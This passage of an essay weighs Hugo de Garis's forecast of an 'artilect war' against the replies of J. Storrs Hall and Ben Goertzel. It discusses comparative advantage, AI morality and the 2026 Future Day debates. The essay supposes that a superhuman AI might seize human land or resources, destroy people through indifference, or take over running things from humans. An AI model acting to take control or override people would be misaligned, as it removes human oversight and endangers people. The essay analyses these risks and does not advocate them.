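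Hall supports the link between intelligence and virtue by noting that people with higher IQs commit less crime. He also cites a 2006 World Bank survey in which natural resources make up 26% of wealth in poor countries but only 2% in rich ones. About 80% of wealth in rich countries is intangible, mostly people's education and the value of institutions such as the rule of law. Hall concludes that cheating benefits the cheater only in the short run and that smarter beings are more likely to understand this.

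But this evidence concerns people dealing with others roughly equal to them. People benefit from being honest when anyone they cheat can sue them, shun them or retaliate. Countries with excellent courts at home have still robbed weaker countries.

The same problem affects Hall's use of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Axelrod, a political scientist, had programs meet repeatedly and choose each time whether to cooperate or cheat. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's last move, so a program that cheated it was punished in the next round. Humans couldn't punish an artilect. Hall acknowledges the difficulty under "The Bad News," where he says that large differences in ability among AIs could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favors. The difference between an artilect and a person would be much larger.

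Hall also appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbor Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets, Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you trade him 12 widgets for them. You now have 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours. Hall concludes that AIs and people will both do better by trading, however productive the AIs become.

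The arithmetic is right, but it compares trading with Joe only to leaving him alone. Suppose you were a million times faster, roughly the advantage de Garis gives electronic signals over nerves. Joe would gain as much from trading as before, but you would now save less than two thousandths of a second a day. If you wanted the land under his workshop, you would gain far more by taking it. The principle of comparative advantage can't rule that out, because it assumes that Joe keeps what he owns.

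Hall didn't expect people to live on such trades for long. The week after the workshop, he summed up its session on economics in the Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement* (2009). If a human-level AI cost a million dollars in 2020, it would cost a thousand in 2030 and one dollar in 2040, give or take a decade. Nobody would hire a person when the equivalent cost a dollar, so people would have to live on capital. Hall called this "a major liberating event for the human race" but added that it needed planning.

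That is a plausible kind of utopia if everyone has capital. If only some people do, the rest have a reason besides extinction to oppose AI, and de Garis's account of the Terrans leaves it out.

Hall rejects at least part of the third of de Garis's five premises. He thinks people can choose whether to build a superhuman machine with a conscience, and that a morality they gave it at the start should be stable, though he doesn't claim they could go on giving it orders. Hall is probably right that moral circuits needn't drift, but his answer assumes engineers know how to build morality into the machine, and he says little about how they would do it.

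Hall's argument weakens the fourth and fifth premises less. If AIs turn out to be kind, the Terrans are mistaken, but people can go to war over a mistaken belief. Some Terrans might not even be reassured by kind AIs, because anyone who cares about species dominance could object to being ruled by a machine, however wise. The call for papers for Hall's workshop included the suggestion that if people made AIs both smarter and morally better than themselves, "wiser minds ought to be running things", and the question of whether people would have a duty to obey them.

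### Goertzel and the Future Day debates

Goertzel has helped organize research on artificial general intelligence since the 2000s, and he spoke at the same 2009 workshop as Hall. He and de Garis debated in 2025 and 2026 at Future Day, an annual event about the future, with Adam Ford moderating.

In 2025, de Garis expected human-level AI within a decade, and Goertzel thought it might take only three years. De Garis's date is a little earlier than the one he gave in 1989, when he allowed two generations.

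Both dates are hard to reconcile with de Garis's forecast of a war in the second half of the century. If human-level AI arrives by 2035, it will come at least fifteen years before the earliest date for the war and more than fifty years before a war in 2090. De Garis has to explain why machines would stay near human level for so long, or else predict an earlier war.

De Garis originally expected progress to be slow because researchers would have to decipher the brain piece by piece. But developers built today's language models by training large networks on enormous amounts of text, without waiting for neuroscience to do this. Progress might still be slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, but de Garis can no longer rely on the brain's complexity to explain why the two camps would have time to arm.

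The 2026 debate was about whether the artilect war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds*, de Garis spoke first, for more than twenty minutes, Goertzel answered him, and Ford asked what would motivate an AI to be moral. Goertzel then discussed whether a superintelligence would be indifferent or compassionate.

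Indifference would be enough to justify the Terrans' fears. An indifferent artilect might do us no harm if it left for another star, but one that had a use for Earth's matter or energy could destroy us without ill will, just as someone paving a driveway kills the ants underneath.

Shapira reports in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that Goertzel is optimistic that superintelligence will be good for humanity. But understanding alone doesn't seem to make a mind compassionate. People know far more than they once did about how pigs feel, and they still keep them in factory farms. Some people do give up meat after learning about those farms, so knowledge can matter a great deal to a mind that already cares a little. The machine's starting values therefore matter more than its intelligence, and Hall's idea of building in a conscience from the beginning looks more promising than waiting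 for one to appear.

Even a compassionate superintelligence might not leave people in charge, just as loving parents don't let a small child run the household. Goertzel's optimism therefore answers the fear of extinction, but it doesn't settle whether humanity should want to be number two.

Goertzel accepts the first two premises. He rejects the Terrans' view that the third leads to disaster, since people wouldn't need to control a superintelligence that treated them well. He also has grounds to reject the fifth, because people who shared his optimism would have no reason to fight. But the Terrans would have to believe him before anyone built the machine, and they think nobody can calculate the risk in advance.

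Goertzel also argues for what Shapira calls "decentralized acceleration", which means building human-level AI faster and spreading the work among many groups. In one of de Garis's stories, the Cosmists are a few hundred people on a secret asteroid, so the Terrans have a single target. If thousands of groups around the world could build an artilect, the Terrans would have no single place to attack, and they might lose before they had an army. The artilect war would then be less likely even if Goertzel were wrong about compassion. But if the Terrans saw this coming, they would have a reason to strike early, while there were only a few groups to stop.

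### What de Garis has kept and changed

De Garis still uses the framework of his 2005 book. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* summarizes a June 2026 interview in which he again described Cosmists, Terrans, and minds trillions of trillions of times more capable than ours. He was still torn between the grandeur of the artilects and the danger to humanity, and he doubted that people could guarantee long-term control over machines that keep improving themselves.

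De Garis now looks beyond nanotechnology for his hardware, to "femtotech", engineering at about the scale of the atomic nucleus. If components were a million times smaller in each dimension, 10^18 times as many would fit in the same space. If signals also took a millionth of the time to travel between them, the machine could do 10^24 (a trillion trillion) times as much computing. Nobody knows how to build such components, but his argument never depended on so large a gap in computing power.

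De Garis's forecast of war now sounds less certain. In 2001, in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he saw "no way out of a gigadeath artilect war". In the 2026 summary, humanity "may face" one. He may not have changed his mind, though, because the wording is the summary's and he had hedged in much the same way in 2008.

His economic forecast in the 2001 essay was wrong. He expected people to spend hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on brain-based computing within ten to twenty years, but the world's total economic output in 2021 was only about a hundred trillion. The pressure he had in mind is real even without those figures, and in 2026 he was still discussing the race between the United States and China.

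What seems to be new is his experience of using AI. Current systems impress him, and he treats them almost as intellectual companions.

### The two camps in 2026

People who work on or write about AI were divided in 2026 over whether to build superhuman machines, but they didn't fit neatly into Cosmists and Terrans. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, told The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast, that a pause was not enough and that people should never create general superintelligence. The Terrans want the same ban, but Yampolskiy says he likes technology, and he wasn't calling for a war. On the other side, Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist writer, describes an event that January on a "central divide" over human-level AI, where the case against Yudkowsky was that his warnings ignore the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. These are specialists and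 enthusiasts, so their dispute is poor evidence of a split in the general public. Their dispute also differs from the one de Garis predicted. His Cosmists would risk humanity because they think an artilect is worth more, while Hall and Goertzel want to build superhuman AI because they expect people to benefit from it. Hall and Goertzel disagree with Yampolskiy mainly about how dangerous the machines would be. Evidence can change people's minds about that, although the most convincing evidence might come only after somebody had built one.
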